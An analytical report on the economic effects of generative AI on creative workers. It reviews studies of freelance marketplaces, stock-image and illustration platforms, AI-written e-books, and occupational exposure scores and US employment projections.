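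Telling people that an ad was made with AI can cancel its advantage. In the research that NYU Stern describes, disclosure cut clicks by 31.5%. If that reduction applied to an ad with the full 19% advantage, the ad would get about 18% fewer clicks than the human-made one. Fans of a novelist or musician may care more about who made the work than people scrolling past an ad do, and clicks are a poor measure of whether those fans will buy a book or a concert ticket.

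Lower costs are a more consistent result, at least for ads. Researchers who tested personalised AI videos in a field experiment say AI can cut the cost of producing video ads by about 90% (MIT Initiative on the Digital Economy, 2025). The videos raised customer engagement by 6 to 9 percentage points compared with personalised images or a generic video. The experiment did not include personalised videos made by people, which would usually be too expensive to produce for each customer.

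These results are hard to extend to a feature film or a large game, because most participants worked for a day or less, and even the freelance projects averaged only about 25 hours. Small faults add up over a longer work. If each of 20 scenes independently has a 95% chance of being good enough, the chance that all 20 are is only about 36%. Someone has to notice the bad scenes and remake them, and a person working alone has no colleague to point them out. AI-made feature films are a better test of whether one person or a small team can keep a long work good enough throughout.

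Higher output in an experiment doesn't necessarily mean higher income. Ju and Aral paid each participant $9, with a chance of a $100 prize, so there was no market price that could fall as people made more ads. Participants with AI also had an advantage over a group without it, but in a real market, competing designers and their clients can buy the same tools. A designer who finishes a job in a third less time earns more if her price stays the same and she can find extra work. If competition cuts her price by a third, her hourly income stays the same, and she needs more commissions to earn what she did before. Hiring and pay data from freelance marketplaces can show which is happening.

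## Freelance marketplaces: hiring, pay and the value of skill

Online marketplaces such as Upwork and Fiverr can show a change in demand within months, because a client who no longer needs a freelance illustrator doesn't post another job. A company would have to make a staff illustrator redundant or wait for her to leave. The marketplaces also record who hired whom, when and often at what price.

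Hui, Reshef and Zhou (2024), in *The Short-Term Effects of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Employment*, chose Upwork because its clients hire for small and medium-sized tasks and can make a new decision each time. The average freelancer in the data started a job every two or three months and earned around $200 a month on the platform, so for many it was presumably a sideline. Brookings' *Is generative AI a job killer?*, a plainer account by the same researchers, adds that salaried jobs usually combine many tasks, only some of which AI can do. A freelance job, by contrast, is often a single deliverable.

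Marketplace data exclude work that people find elsewhere. A designer who loses clients on Upwork may find others by word of mouth, although Hui and colleagues cite evidence that online and offline hiring are poor substitutes for each other.

### Comparing two kinds of job

The Craigslist studies could compare cities because the website reached them in different years. ChatGPT reached most clients at once, so researchers use difference-in-differences to compare kinds of work instead.

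Suppose clients post 1,000 logo jobs a month before an image generator appears and 700 afterwards. Over the same period, posts for data entry, which the generator can't do, fall from 500 to 450. Logo posts are down 30%, but the 10% fall in data entry suggests that demand fell across the whole site. Without the generator, logo posts would probably also have fallen 10%, to 900. The generator's estimated effect is therefore a loss of 200 logo jobs a month, or 22% of that 900.

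This comparison works only if, without AI, logo jobs would have followed the same trend as data-entry jobs. Researchers check whether the two moved together beforehand, but that can't rule out another shock that hit logo jobs in the same month. The comparison jobs must also be unaffected by AI. If chatbots are taking data-entry work too, the estimate of AI's effect is too small. The early studies used video and audio work as comparisons, which would be hard to defend given the tools of late 2026.

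Studies often use logarithms for this calculation. Here ln(0.7) − ln(0.9) is −0.25, which converts to a percentage change of e^(−0.25) − 1, or −22%. The log difference and the percentage change are nearly the same for small effects but far apart for large ones.

### What happened after ChatGPT and the first image generators

Hui and colleagues followed about 80,000 Upwork freelancers from January 2022 to April 2023. After ChatGPT came out in November 2022, people who offered writing, editing or proofreading started 2% fewer jobs a month and earned 5.2% less than freelancers in less affected occupations. After DALL-E 2 and Midjourney came out earlier that year, designers and artists started 2.1% fewer jobs and also earned 5.2% less. The losses were still growing when the data ended, according to Brookings.

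Better freelancers were no more protected from the losses than others, whether Hui and colleagues measured quality by past earnings, client ratings, hourly rates or the skill that earlier jobs had required. They also found suggestive evidence that the best freelancers lost more than others. They think AI may let weaker freelancers deliver work close to the standard of the best, so clients see less reason to pay extra. This fits Doshi and Hauser's experiment, in which the least creative writers gained most from AI.

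Demirci, Hannane and Zhu (2025), in *Who is AI replacing?*, counted job posts on another large platform, which they don't name. Within eight months of ChatGPT's release, posts for writing and coding had fallen 21% relative to data entry, video and audio work. Posts for image creation fell 17% after the image generators arrived. The 2024 draft of the study breaks these down:

| Type of work | Change in job posts relative to comparison jobs |
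|---|---|
| Writing | −30% |
| Software, app and web development | −21% |
| Graphic design | −18% |
| 3D modelling | −16% |
| Engineering | −10% |

These falls are much larger than the 2% fall in jobs on Upwork, but they come from a different platform and count job posts rather than jobs. Clients on that platform hired someone for as few as a quarter of their posts, so many of the missing posts might never have led to paid work.

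The result for images is also less certain than the one for writing. In the draft's summary figures, graphic design and 3D modelling rose from 27.6% to 30.2% of all posts, a similar proportional rise to that of the comparison jobs, which went from 12.2% to 13.5%, while writing fell from 10.0% to 7.9%. The method probably produces an estimated fall in image work because it gives small countries as much weight as large ones, so demand in the largest markets may have held up better.

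The writing and coding jobs that remained were more complex and paid better, but this doesn't necessarily mean that anyone got a raise. If clients post equal numbers of $50 and $250 jobs and then stop posting the $50 jobs, average pay rises from $150 to $250 while half the jobs disappear. Freelancers also faced more competition for each job. Knowledge at Wharton describes research on 312,143 freelancers in which many newcomers joined a platform after ChatGPT's release and established workers changed how they competed.

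*Payrolls to Prompts* (2026) tracks what thousands of companies spent on freelance marketplaces and on AI providers between 2021 and 2025, and finds that firms are replacing freelance labour with AI. This is more direct evidence than a fall in job posts, which could have other causes. But the effect varies across freelance work. Complexity Science Hub's *How Is Generative AI Impacting the Freelance Job Market?*, which reports on more than 3 million job postings, rejects the idea of a general wave of job losses.

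### A leaked model and the market for anime portraits

Cheaper pictures seem to have brought in more money on Mihuashi, China's leading platform for commissioning art. In October 2022, three days after the American company NovelAI opened its image service, hackers leaked its image model. The leak let anyone run the model, which drew only anime-style pictures, for almost nothing. Zhang, Yuan and Xiong (2023), in *The Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Market Equilibrium*, used the leak as a natural experiment, because few people in China had been able to use image generators before. They compared full-length portraits of anime characters on Mihuashi with wallpapers, which they expected the model to draw badly.

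Zhang and colleagues report that prices fell 64%, orders rose 121% and revenue rose 56%. As percentages, these figures contradict one another. If prices fell 64% and orders rose 121%, revenue would be 0.36 × 2.21, or about 80% of its old level. The figures are in fact changes in logarithms. Converted, they give these multiples of what the wallpaper market would predict, where 1 means no change:

| | Average price | Number of orders | Revenue |
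|---|---|---|---|
| All portrait orders | 0.53 | 3.4 | 1.8 |
| Completed orders only | 0.61 | 3.2 | 2.0 |
| Orders for personal use | 0.37 | 19 | 7.1 |
| Orders for commercial use | 0.91 | 1.5 | 1.3 |

Prices therefore fell by about 47%, and revenue rose by about 76%. The price elasticity, calculated as the change in log orders divided by the change in log price, is about 1.9, well above the 1 needed for total spending to grow when prices fall. Most of the extra orders came from individuals who wanted a picture for themselves, like the café that starts buying drawings once they are cheap.

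The elasticity is only a rough guide. Thousands of new cheap orders lower the average price even if no artist cuts her rates, and Zhang and colleagues used the bottom of each client's price range, not the final payment. The comparison also uses only two categories. If a popular new game made people want anime portraits that winter, the estimated effect of the leak would include the extra orders.

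Artists who had joined Mihuashi before the leak won 97% of the completed orders after it, so newcomers with image generators did not take over the market. But the data stop in February 2023, less than five months after the leak. The data also don't show how many artists shared the money, how long they worked or whether they used AI. Mihuashi, the intermediary, takes 5% of each order, so it gained whenever total revenue rose.

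The results probably differ from Upwork's because the buyers were different. A business that needs twelve banners has little use for more, even at a lower price, but someone who has invented a character for an online game may commission several portraits of her if each costs half as much.

### When skill matters less

Economists call it commoditisation when buyers treat workers as interchangeable and choose more by price than by skill. Fukui, Nakamura and Steinsson (2026), in *The Commoditization of Labor*, model a job as a set of tasks. The firm's technology determines the result of some, as when a café's espresso machine makes the coffee, and the worker's know-how determines the rest. If the share s of tasks is standardised, output is

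z^s × ω^(1−s)

where z is the quality of the technology and ω is the quality of the worker. With nothing standardised, a worker who is twice as good produces twice as much. With 80% of the tasks standardised, she produces only about 15% more, since 2^0.2 is 1.15.

An employer with good technology then has less reason to wait for the best applicant. It can fill the post quickly with almost anyone, so its bargaining position improves. In the model, pay at such a firm can fall even as output per worker rises. Unlike with automation, the firm still needs a person for every task. But if all firms are alike and all standardise, workers can also find another job easily, and their share of output stays the same.

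The model depends on imperfect competition for workers and on lasting jobs that stay valuable to the firm while vacant. A one-off logo commission doesn't meet the second condition, because it leaves no job to refill. When Fukui and colleagues assumed that vacant jobs lose all their value, more standardisation raised workers' share of output instead of lowering it. Freelance data can therefore test whether clients care less about skill, but can't test the model's whole explanation for falling wages.

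Siddiq and Zhang ran that test on 49,610 Upwork freelancers who completed 2.26 million contracts between January 2021 and March 2026. They divided each freelancer's profile into four parts: self-description, education and employment history, reputation on the site, and hourly rate. A language model turned each passage of text into 384 numbers, so that passages with similar meanings had similar numbers. For every quarter, Siddiq and Zhang then predicted how many contracts each freelancer would get and calculated how much each part of the profile affected the prediction.

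After ChatGPT's release, they compared the most exposed category, translation, with categories that had no exposure:

| | Whole period after release | Final four quarters |
|---|---|---|
| Contracts | −7.0% | −9.6% |
| Contribution of skill signals | −7.8% | −10.1% |
| Contribution of price | +1.1% | +1.8% |

The skill signals combine the first three parts of the profile, each of which lost a similar amount. The effects were still growing more than three years after ChatGPT's release.

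The 7.8% figure is weaker evidence than it looks, because a profile also reveals what someone does for a living. When demand for translators falls, a model that can identify a translator from her profile will predict fewer contracts for her, and the method may record this as a loss in the value of her skills. Siddiq and Zhang acknowledge that the four contributions together must fall by roughly as much as contracts do. The more informative result is that price gained weight while everything else lost weight.

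Two further tests address commoditisation more directly. Before ChatGPT, freelancers with stronger profiles got more contracts. In the final four quarters, that advantage had shrunk by about 10% more in the most exposed category than in unexposed ones, and demand had moved about 8% further towards freelancers with lower rates. To check whether this was chance, Siddiq and Zhang shuffled the exposure scores among job categories 2,000 times. The change in the profile advantage was matched in 17% of the shuffles and the shift towards lower rates in 12%, but both were matched together in only 0.5%. The evidence favours commoditisation but is not conclusive.

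All the profiles come from a single snapshot in March 2026. If a copywriter rewrote her description in 2025 to stress editing AI drafts, the analysis treats it as her description in 2021 too. The snapshot also leaves out people who had closed their accounts, who may well have lost the most work. Posted rates are a smaller problem, because in the hourly contracts, rates differed much more between freelancers than they changed for any one person.

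The study's main limitation for artists is that its exposure score measures what language models can do. The score is highest for translation, at 0.8, compared with 0.667 for creative writing, 0.05 for illustration and animation, and zero for graphic design. Visual artists therefore mostly serve as the comparison group. The study is evidence that clients value writers' and translators' skills less than before, but it provides little evidence about illustrators. If image generators also made clients value illustrators' skills less, the study will have underestimated the effect on writing.

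These results can be reconciled with Demirci and colleagues' finding that the remaining jobs were more complex and better paid. Clients may still pay well for difficult work while no longer paying extra for a highly rated freelancer to do simple work.

### Thirty freelancers in Bangladesh

For *Using the Tool That Replaces You*, Hasan (2026) interviewed 30 Bangladeshi online freelancers between May and August 2025. Twenty-one used generative AI in their work, including 10 of the 11 in design and media. Sixteen said it was replacing freelance work, and 13 of those 16 also used it themselves. Eleven of the 16 thought the losses fell on others, such as beginners, people doing basic tasks or people in other fields.

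One freelancer described an unwritten rule among his peers that nobody would design a logo for less than five dollars. By 2025, people were charging one to three dollars. He blamed inexperienced newcomers first, and then template websites and AI. When another freelancer asked why a client had offered less for a design, the client replied, "I can do this with AI, too." The client didn't have to prove this to offer less, so an exposure score based on what AI can actually do would miss this kind of pressure.

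Freelancers adopt AI to keep up, but their competitors and clients have the same tools, so the price of the work falls. Hasan calls this an adoption bind. But a lower price per logo doesn't necessarily mean a lower hourly income. One designer said that a logo used to take three to five days and that AI could now make one in 15 minutes at most. At eight hours a day, a five-dollar logo that took three days paid about 21 cents an hour. A two-dollar logo that took 15 minutes would pay eight dollars an hour, before counting the time spent finding clients and making changes. The difficulty is that the designer would need two and a half times as many orders to earn the same total.

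Some clients now send an AI-generated idea as the brief, and a designer has to redo it. Rajpal (2026), in *From Producing to Validating*, argues that this work pays less than original work and gives freelancers less chance to build their skills. Translators faced a similar change when agencies began paying them a lower rate to correct machine translations, although correcting a fluent but wrong sentence can take more care than translating it from scratch. This adds to the problem Petre and Ticona identified for beginners, because clients can now do the simple jobs that once taught them the trade.

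Hasan's interviews can't show how common any of this is. Twenty-five of the 30 interviewees were students, only three directly described pressure on prices, and none said their own use of AI had lowered what they charged.

### Selling labour

Suppose an illustrator draws 20 commissions a month at $100 each. If her price falls by 47%, as the average did on Mihuashi, she needs 38 to earn the same $2,000. If AI halves the time each picture takes, she spends almost as many hours drawing as before, and she has 38 clients to deal with instead of 20.

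Whether she can find the extra 18 commissions depends on her market. Total revenue for anime portraits rose 76%, so artists there could earn more on average if their number stayed the same, but revenue per artist would have fallen by about 12% if their number had doubled. Writers on the platforms that Hui and Demirci studied faced falling demand as well as more competition, so the forecast that independents will earn more looks weakest for them.

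Some freelancers can avoid part of this by taking on whole projects, but the client still pays once for each job. An illustrator paid $100 for a poster normally gets nothing extra if it sells a million train tickets. An independent creator who sells finished works can sell the same picture or novel many times.

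## Markets for finished images and books: entry, sales and displacement

Generative AI lets a photographer or novelist finish more works in a year, but it does the same for her competitors and lets people enter the market who couldn't draw or write well enough before. Audiences can benefit from the extra works when nobody knows in advance which works will succeed. Whether creators benefit depends on how many of the extra works sell and whose sales they replace.

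### Stock images

Stock-image websites license ready-made pictures to businesses, bloggers and journalists. *Generative AI in Equilibrium* (Goldberg and Lam, 2025) studies a large platform where buyers pay a monthly subscription and the image's maker gets 33% of the net price. If a buyer pays $30 for ten images, each one earns its maker about $1, but 73% of the images had never sold.

In December 2022 the platform announced that it would accept AI images if sellers labelled them, and six months later it began accepting them. For copyright reasons, it kept them out of its "editorial" category, which includes pictures of real brands. Sellers could offer an AI picture of a tennis ball but not one of a Starbucks shop. Goldberg and Lam treated each of 1,841 search terms as a small market. They compared unbranded markets, which AI images could enter, with 395 branded ones, which were closed to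 AI images.

This comparison is cleaner than those available for freelance work, where chatbots could also do some of the jobs used for comparison. Both kinds of market were on the same website, so a redesigned search page or a fall in advertising would have affected both. All images cost the same, so discounts can't explain a change in sales. The labels are fairly reliable because the platform screens uploads and suspends sellers who lie about using AI.

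The paper's introduction gives increases of 78% in the number of images and 39% in sales. Like the Mihuashi figures, these are changes in logarithms, so the table converts them to percentages. The last column comes from Goldberg (2026), in *Generative AI & Creative Goods*, which revises the results.

| Change in unbranded markets, relative to branded ones | 2025 version | 2026 version |
|---|---|---|
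| New images per month | +119% | +136% |
| Active sellers | +88% | +47% |
| Sales | +48% | +82% |
| New non-AI images | −20% | −15% |
| Active non-AI sellers | −22% | −29% |
| Sales of non-AI images | −32% | −28% |

In both versions, the market grew while people who worked without AI lost sales and left. Sales per active seller fell by about a fifth in the 2025 figures, because the number of sellers grew faster than sales, but rose by about a quarter in the 2026 figures. Sales per new image fell in both versions, so sellers needed to upload more images to make the same number of sales.

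The 2026 figures suggest that average sales per non-AI seller stayed about the same, because total sales and the number of sellers fell by similar amounts. Goldberg thinks the weaker sellers left, which should have raised the average. If it didn't rise, many of the remaining sellers were probably selling less than before.

The number of new non-AI images fell by about 14% in the six months after the announcement, before the platform accepted any AI images. Goldberg and Lam attribute this to sellers reacting to the news. Some buyers may also have begun to generate their own pictures, which is easier for a tennis ball than for a news photograph of a real shop. Goldberg and Lam consider this less likely because buyers come to the platform for legally safe images. If it did happen, the estimates include more than the effect of AI sellers.

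Photographers might also have switched from photographing tennis balls to photographing Starbucks shops, which would exaggerate the gap between the two kinds of market. Goldberg and Lam tried another comparison designed to reduce this problem and got broadly similar results.

Non-AI output fell by about 17% in markets where most pictures showed people, compared with 23% elsewhere. The platform requires a signed release from the people shown, which may give photographers a legal way to set their work apart. Specialising in an obscure subject gave less protection, because AI images came to make up almost all production in some of the smallest markets. Goldberg's 2026 version reports that AI images closely resemble one another and that non-AI sellers have moved into niches with a more distinctive look.

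AI images have since become nearly as common as all others on Adobe Stock. PetaPixel's *Almost Half of the Images on Adobe Stock Are AI-Generated* (2025) reports a count by the photographer Robert Kneschke, who found that sellers had uploaded almost as many AI images in three years as other works in the previous twenty.

### Illustrators on Pixiv

Pixiv is a Japanese website where artists post anime-style illustrations and comics that anyone can view for free. Artists earn money when viewers subscribe to extra work, commission a picture or buy a printed book. *Does Generative AI Crowd Out Human Creators?* (Kim, Jin and Lee, 2026) studies what happened on Pixiv after NovelAI opened its image service in October 2022, days before the leak that cut prices on Mihuashi.

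The study compared illustrators with comic artists. A comic character needs the same hair and jacket in every panel. NovelAI's generator relied partly on chance, so the same instruction could produce a different jacket each time. By November 2022, AI images made up 22% of new illustrations but only 4% of new comics.

Illustrators who had joined before the launch posted about 10% less than if they had followed the same trend as comic artists. Among those who usually linked to places where viewers could pay them, the fall was 14.3%. Part of that larger fall arises because the comparison group, commercial comic artists, increased their output by about 12% relative to other comic artists. This weakens the evidence that earning money made illustrators cut back more.

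Fewer than 0.5% of existing artists used AI for most of their later posts, but about 23,000 new illustrators arrived who posted mainly AI images. There were only about 3% as many of these newcomers as existing illustrators, but each posted about 15 pictures a month, compared with 1.6 for an existing illustrator.

Viewers bookmark pictures they like, and Kim and colleagues could see when each bookmark was made. After the launch, illustrations gained fewer new bookmarks relative to comics. In their first few months online, AI illustrations drew about 63 bookmarks a month, compared with 75 for non-AI ones. An artist who posts ten times as often can attract far more attention in total, even if each picture is slightly less popular.

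Competition from AI seems to explain at least some of the loss. Much of the art on Pixiv is fan art based on franchises such as *Pokémon*. Illustrators who worked on franchises that attracted many AI images cut back more and lost more bookmarks. The most exposed illustrators stopped using some of the descriptive tags that were common on AI posts. They also spread their work across more franchises, so a *Pokémon* artist might start drawing *Naruto* as well.

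Orders rose on Mihuashi after the same launch because portraits became cheaper. Pixiv was already free to browse, so lower production costs couldn't attract viewers by reducing prices. However, the study has no data on artists' income, and some illustrators may have posted less because they had more paid work.

The data end in March 2023. Image models have since become much better at keeping a character consistent, so comic artists may be less protected now.

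### E-books on Amazon

Reimers and Waldfogel (2026), in *AI and the Quantity and Quality of Creative Products*, found that the number of new English-language e-books on Amazon rose from about 100,000 a month in 2022 to more than 300,000 in late 2025. They ran the first 1,000 words of about 48,000 books through software that detects AI text. It found almost no AI text in books from before 2023, but flagged 30% of new books in 2023 and over 60% in 2025.

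Amazon said its internal figures didn't show an increase on that scale but wouldn't share them, according to FlowingData (2026). But the estimated increase is close to what the detection software's results would imply if AI books had simply been added to the old total.

The number of new books grew fastest in non-fiction. The busiest month for travel books in 2025 had nine times as many new titles as the busiest month in 2022. Self-help grew fivefold and romance threefold, while general literature and fiction grew by about a third.

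Reimers and Waldfogel measured a book's quality by how many readers had rated it, adjusted for how long it had been on sale. This measures popularity more than literary merit. After they allowed for category and release date, AI books had about 61% fewer ratings than others. Most of the gap arose because less successful authors were more likely to use AI. Among books by the same author, only 35% to 40% of the gap remained, and it shrank between 2023 and 2025.

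Average quality fell, but the number of moderately popular books rose because the growth in releases outweighed each book's lower chance of success. The 200 most popular books in each category and month were no more popular than before, but lower-ranked books were more popular.

Reimers and Waldfogel sharply lowered their estimates of readers' gains as they revised the paper. They measure these gains as consumer surplus, the value people get from books beyond what they pay.

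| Version | Estimated gain in consumer surplus |
|---|---|
| January 2026 | 25% to 50% in the long run |
| Summary published on 1 May 2026 | About 5%, or 10% if releases stayed at three times their old level |
| Revision of May 2026 | 0.4% in 2023, 3.3% in 2024 and 7.2% in 2025 |

The January version had no direct measure of which books used AI. The May revision used the detection software to estimate how much value readers would lose without the AI books released each year. The estimate for 2025 ranges from about 3% to 10%, depending on how readily readers would replace one book with another. The latest version, retitled *AI and the Quantity and Usage of Creative Products*, describes the gain only as modest.

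The gain in consumer surplus came from having more books, as their average quality fell. NBER's *How Large Language Models Are Reshaping the Book Market* (2026), which summarises an earlier version of the study, reports that consumer surplus would have fallen by 13% with the same drop in quality but no increase in the number of books.

Reimers and Waldfogel found no sign that AI drove established authors out of the market. Authors who had published before 2023 released more books from 2024 onwards. The latest version of their paper also reports that these authors' output of non-AI books stayed stable, which implies that the extra books contained AI text. But an author can publish more and still earn less if each book sells fewer copies.

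### Self-published fiction and dilution

*Generative AI floods and dilutes the market for books*, by Tuhin Chakrabarty and three colleagues, uses the sales data that Reimers and Waldfogel lacked. A large publisher gave them daily Amazon sales for self-published novels in genres such as romance, crime and fantasy. They checked the full text of 14,419 books released between January 2023 and March 2026 for AI writing. None of the books disclosed whether they contained any.

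| Share of text flagged as AI | Share of books | Share of copies sold | Share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 62.9% | 71.7% | 72.5% |
| Up to 25% | 17.1% | 16.2% | 16.2% |
| Over 25% | 20.0% | 12.1% | 11.3% |

These sales cover any advance orders and about the first 90 days after each book's launch. On average, a book with over 25% AI text earned about half as much as one with none. But the over-25% group's share of all copies sold in a quarter rose from almost nothing in early 2023 to about 20% by mid-2026.

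The sample shows signs of dilution. Between the first quarter of 2023 and the first quarter of 2026, the number of books that sold at least one copy grew 19.2-fold, while revenue grew 8.9-fold. Average revenue per book with at least one sale therefore fell by about 54%.

That calculation exaggerates the fall, because the sample contains no books from before 2023. Every book in it was new at the start, but by 2026 many were old and sold slowly. Suppose 100 books come out every quarter, and each earns $1,000 in its first quarter and $100 in every later one. In the first quarter, 100 books earn $100,000. In the thirteenth, 1,300 books earn $220,000. The number of selling books has grown 13-fold and revenue only 2.2-fold, even though new books earn as much as before.

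Comparing books at the same age avoids this problem. In six of the eight genres, launch revenue per selling book was lower for books released in 2025 than for those released in 2023. Among books with no AI text, it was lower in seven genres, so low-earning AI books can't be the whole explanation. Launch revenue rose in 2024 before dropping.

The fantasy, supernatural and horror group was the exception. AI books arrived there latest and in the smallest numbers, and launch revenue per non-AI book rose 35%. Chakrabarty and colleagues take this as a sign that AI, rather than a general slump in fiction, caused the fall elsewhere. That is reasonable, but fantasy may simply have become more popular. The study has no comparison group like the branded stock images, where a rule kept AI out. It compares genres and years that differ in many ways, so it can show that AI and lower earnings went together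 but can't establish how much of the fall AI caused.

Other evidence in the study has a similar weakness. Non-AI books held 88% of the 25 highest sales ranks in the sample in the months and genres with the fewest AI books, and about 63% in those with the most. Some of that difference would appear even if AI books were no more competitive than before, because a group that supplies more of the books usually fills more of the top places.

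Subscription reading may make dilution worse. Kindle Unlimited, Amazon's subscription service, lets readers borrow as many books as they like for a monthly fee. In genres where more titles were in the service, the lead of non-AI books over AI books in sales was about 8.5 percentage points smaller. Subscribers pay nothing extra to try an unfamiliar author, which may make them more willing to read AI books.

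A few people using AI made a lot of money. Readers spent $1.7 million within a year on just eight books published under the most successful author name. If Amazon kept its usual 30%, the author received about $1.2 million before other costs. By contrast, a romance writer who goes by Coral Hart reportedly published more than 200 novels under 21 names in one year and sold about 50,000 copies in total, or roughly 250 a book.

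Not everyone who adopted AI produced large numbers of books. Books with substantial AI text appeared under 824 author names. Of these names, 385 had another release in the following year, and monthly output rose for 287 of those 385. Some writers use several names, so output and earnings are probably more concentrated than they appear in the data.

The top-earning AI books also shared more rare phrases with existing books than their non-AI counterparts did. Chakrabarty and colleagues looked for phrases of at least five words that appeared in no more than five other books and nowhere in a huge collection of web text. These phrases made up 45% of the text in the 50 top-earning AI books, compared with about 38% in the top non-AI books and 19% in novels that had won or been nominated for literary prizes. This measure can't show that an AI model copied any particular book, but it suggests that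 commercial success with AI came from recombining familiar material, which fits the experiments in which AI made stories more alike.

When American judges decide whether AI companies may train models on copyrighted books, they consider the effect on the market for those books. In *Kadrey v. Meta* (2025), the judge thought market dilution by large numbers of competing AI works could count against a company, but the writers who sued had not supplied evidence of it.

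### Who entered, who left and who earned

| Market | Who entered | Who left or cut back | Who earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stock images | Active sellers rose 47% in the 2026 version | Active non-AI sellers fell 29% | Total sales rose 82%, but non-AI sales fell 28% |
| Pixiv | About 23,000 illustrators posting mainly AI images | Existing illustrators posted about 10% less | Income unknown; illustrations drew fewer bookmarks |
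| All Amazon e-books | Many new authors; monthly releases tripled | No sign that established authors cut back | Authors' income unknown; readers gained modestly |
| Self-published genre fiction | Books with over 25% AI text reached 20% of the sample | Not measured for authors | Launch revenue per book fell in six of eight genres; a few AI authors earned a great deal |

The evidence of crowding out is stronger for images than for books. One reason may be that a buyer who needs a picture of a tennis ball rarely cares who made it, whereas many readers follow particular authors. Established novelists may also find AI more useful than established illustrators do. On Pixiv, hardly any existing artists adopted AI as their main tool, so newcomers got most of the benefit.

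The two book studies are harder to reconcile. Reimers and Waldfogel found that non-AI books were about as popular as before, while Chakrabarty and colleagues found that non-AI books earned less. Reimers and Waldfogel included non-fiction and books from traditional publishers, and used ratings instead of sales. The results may differ because self-published romance and crime suffered more than the rest of the market. Chakrabarty and colleagues' sales data are more relevant to an independent novelist, although the cause of the fall in earnings is less certain.

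The forecast that independents will earn more is therefore true of some newcomers and a few very successful AI users, but not of most people who were already selling. A novelist who earns less per book, like an illustrator who is paid less per commission, has to produce more to keep the same income.

Platforms, including Mihuashi, are better placed than most creators because they take a share of every sale. The stock-image site keeps about two-thirds of the net price, and Pixiv takes 10% of artists' subscription and commission sales on its site. But platforms have to deal with the extra volume. Amazon limits how many books an author can upload in a day, and Pixiv restricted mass uploads in May 2023.

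Releasing music on streaming services is also cheap. PulseAugur's *AI-generated content floods Amazon e-books and music platforms* cites a figure from the streaming service Deezer of about 75,000 AI songs a day, or 44% of all uploads. This second-hand figure counts uploads, not listening. Services usually pay artists from a shared pool of revenue, so AI songs take little money from other musicians if hardly anyone plays them.

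## Job forecasts and official employment figures

Unlike novelists and photographers, who can sell finished works, most art directors, designers and animators sell their time. Governments count their jobs, and forecasters try to predict how many will remain, often starting from exposure scores.

### Scoring an art director's tasks

To build a typical exposure score, researchers take a standard list of an occupation's tasks and ask whether a language model could at least halve the time each one takes. A task gets 1 if the model could do this on its own, 0.5 if it would need extra software built around it, and 0 otherwise. The occupation's score is the average. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Artificial Intelligence (AI) exposure categories* describes this method and several variants, with tasks rated by experts in some and by a language model in others.

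The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Art Directors* lists nine main duties. The hypothetical ratings in this table show how a score of 0.50 can arise.

| Duty | Rating | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Decide how to represent a concept visually | 1 | A chatbot can suggest twenty concepts in a minute |
| Draw up budgets and timelines | 1 | A chatbot can draft both from the brief |
| Choose photographs and artwork | 0.5 | Needs software that searches picture libraries |
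| Develop the overall look | 0.5 | Needs an image tool |
| Review and approve designs | 0.5 | Needs access to the layouts |
| Coordinate with other departments | 0.5 | Needs access to email and calendars |
| Present designs to clients | 0.5 | Needs presentation software |
| Talk to clients about the approach | 0 | Clients want to talk to a person |
| Manage designers | 0 | Mostly conversation and trust |

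The ratings add up to 4.5, which divided by nine gives 0.50. Art directors score about the same in the index Makridis uses in *AI Is Changing Creative Work, but the Arts Aren't Disappearing*. Music directors and composers score highest among the artistic occupations he mentions, at about 0.70. Special effects artists and animators score 0.54, and producers and directors score the same as art directors. Actors score only 0.18 and dancers 0.04, because a language model can't help much with performing on stage.

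In August 2026 the Bureau combined five measures of AI exposure to sort occupations into four categories, from low to very high. Three of the measures are based on judgements about what AI could do, and two on records of how people use Anthropic's Claude and Microsoft's Copilot. The categories only rank occupations against one another, so "very high" doesn't mean that AI can do nearly all of the job.

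Most of these measures leave out image and video generators, and the three theoretical ones assume AI no better than it was in mid-2023, so they are a poor guide to what an image generator can do in an art director's job. In a ranking that considers only image generation, art directors come fourth among about 800 occupations.

### Why a score can't tell help from replacement

Budgeting gets a 1 in the table because a chatbot could halve the time it takes to draft a budget. The rating would be the same whether the art director spent the hour she saved on a better poster, her agency gave her twice as many clients and dismissed a colleague, or the client drafted the budget himself and hired no art director.

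Occupations with similar scores can therefore have very different prospects. TechInformed reports that the Bureau puts both web developers and customer service representatives in its highest category, but expects web developer jobs to grow by nearly 4% by 2035 and customer service jobs to shrink by 5%. The Bureau of Labor Statistics (2025) also notes that a technology can change an occupation's tasks dramatically without affecting employment, and gives smartphones as a likely example.

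Older scores of this kind were right on average but unreliable for individual occupations. The Chicago Fed compared an earlier measure of automation risk with later changes in employment. Employment fell in the high-risk and moderate-risk groups and rose in the low-risk group, but every group included some occupations with large gains and others with large losses.

Some researchers try to distinguish between jobs where AI assists workers and jobs where it replaces them. According to the Daily Herald, Goldman Sachs economists found that job openings had fallen below pre-pandemic levels in occupations where AI mainly substitutes for workers, and had fallen more gradually where it mainly assists them. *The Art in Artificial Intelligence* (Vu and Laghaei, 2026), a study of Canada's creative workers, combines exposure to AI with "complementarity", an estimate of how much AI would assist someone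 in the job. The Future Skills Centre, which the Canadian government funds, supported the study.

They say in their summary that creative occupations have relatively high complementarity, but their table gives weak support for this. About 42% of creative workers are in high-complementarity jobs, compared with 41% of the whole workforce. Among highly exposed creative workers, only 41% are in jobs that AI would mainly assist, compared with 48% of all highly exposed workers.

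Vu and Laghaei's more original idea is to ask how much harm a mistake would do. A wrong dose of medicine can kill someone, while a slightly dull leaflet costs a business very little. They rank tasks by percentile:

| Task | Exposure | Consequence of errors | Use of Claude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Review art or design materials (art directors) | 37 | 12 | 39 |
| Design layouts for print (graphic designers) | 62 | 24 | 89 |
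| Gather information for news stories (journalists) | 74 | 63 | 26 |

Gathering news is the most exposed of these tasks, but people rarely use Claude for it, plausibly because errors are serious. Vu and Laghaei conclude that AI can take a professional designer's work without matching her skill, as long as it is good enough for a client outside the creative industries who would otherwise have hired her. The seriousness of errors explains usage less well for art directors. Errors in reviewing artwork matter even less than errors in a layout, yet people use Claude much less for reviewing artwork. Perhaps they enjoy choosing pictures, or don't trust a chatbot to judge them.

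### What the US government expects

The Bureau of Labor Statistics publishes ten-year projections every year. The latest came out in August 2026, and WageDex's *Art Director Job Outlook* reproduces the figures for several creative occupations. The earlier column comes mainly from the Bureau's *Industry and occupational employment projections overview and highlights, 2024–34* (2026).

| Occupation | Projected change, 2024–34 | Projected change, 2025–35 |
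|---|---|---|
| Art directors | +4.2% | +4.2% |
| Producers and directors | – | +4.0% |
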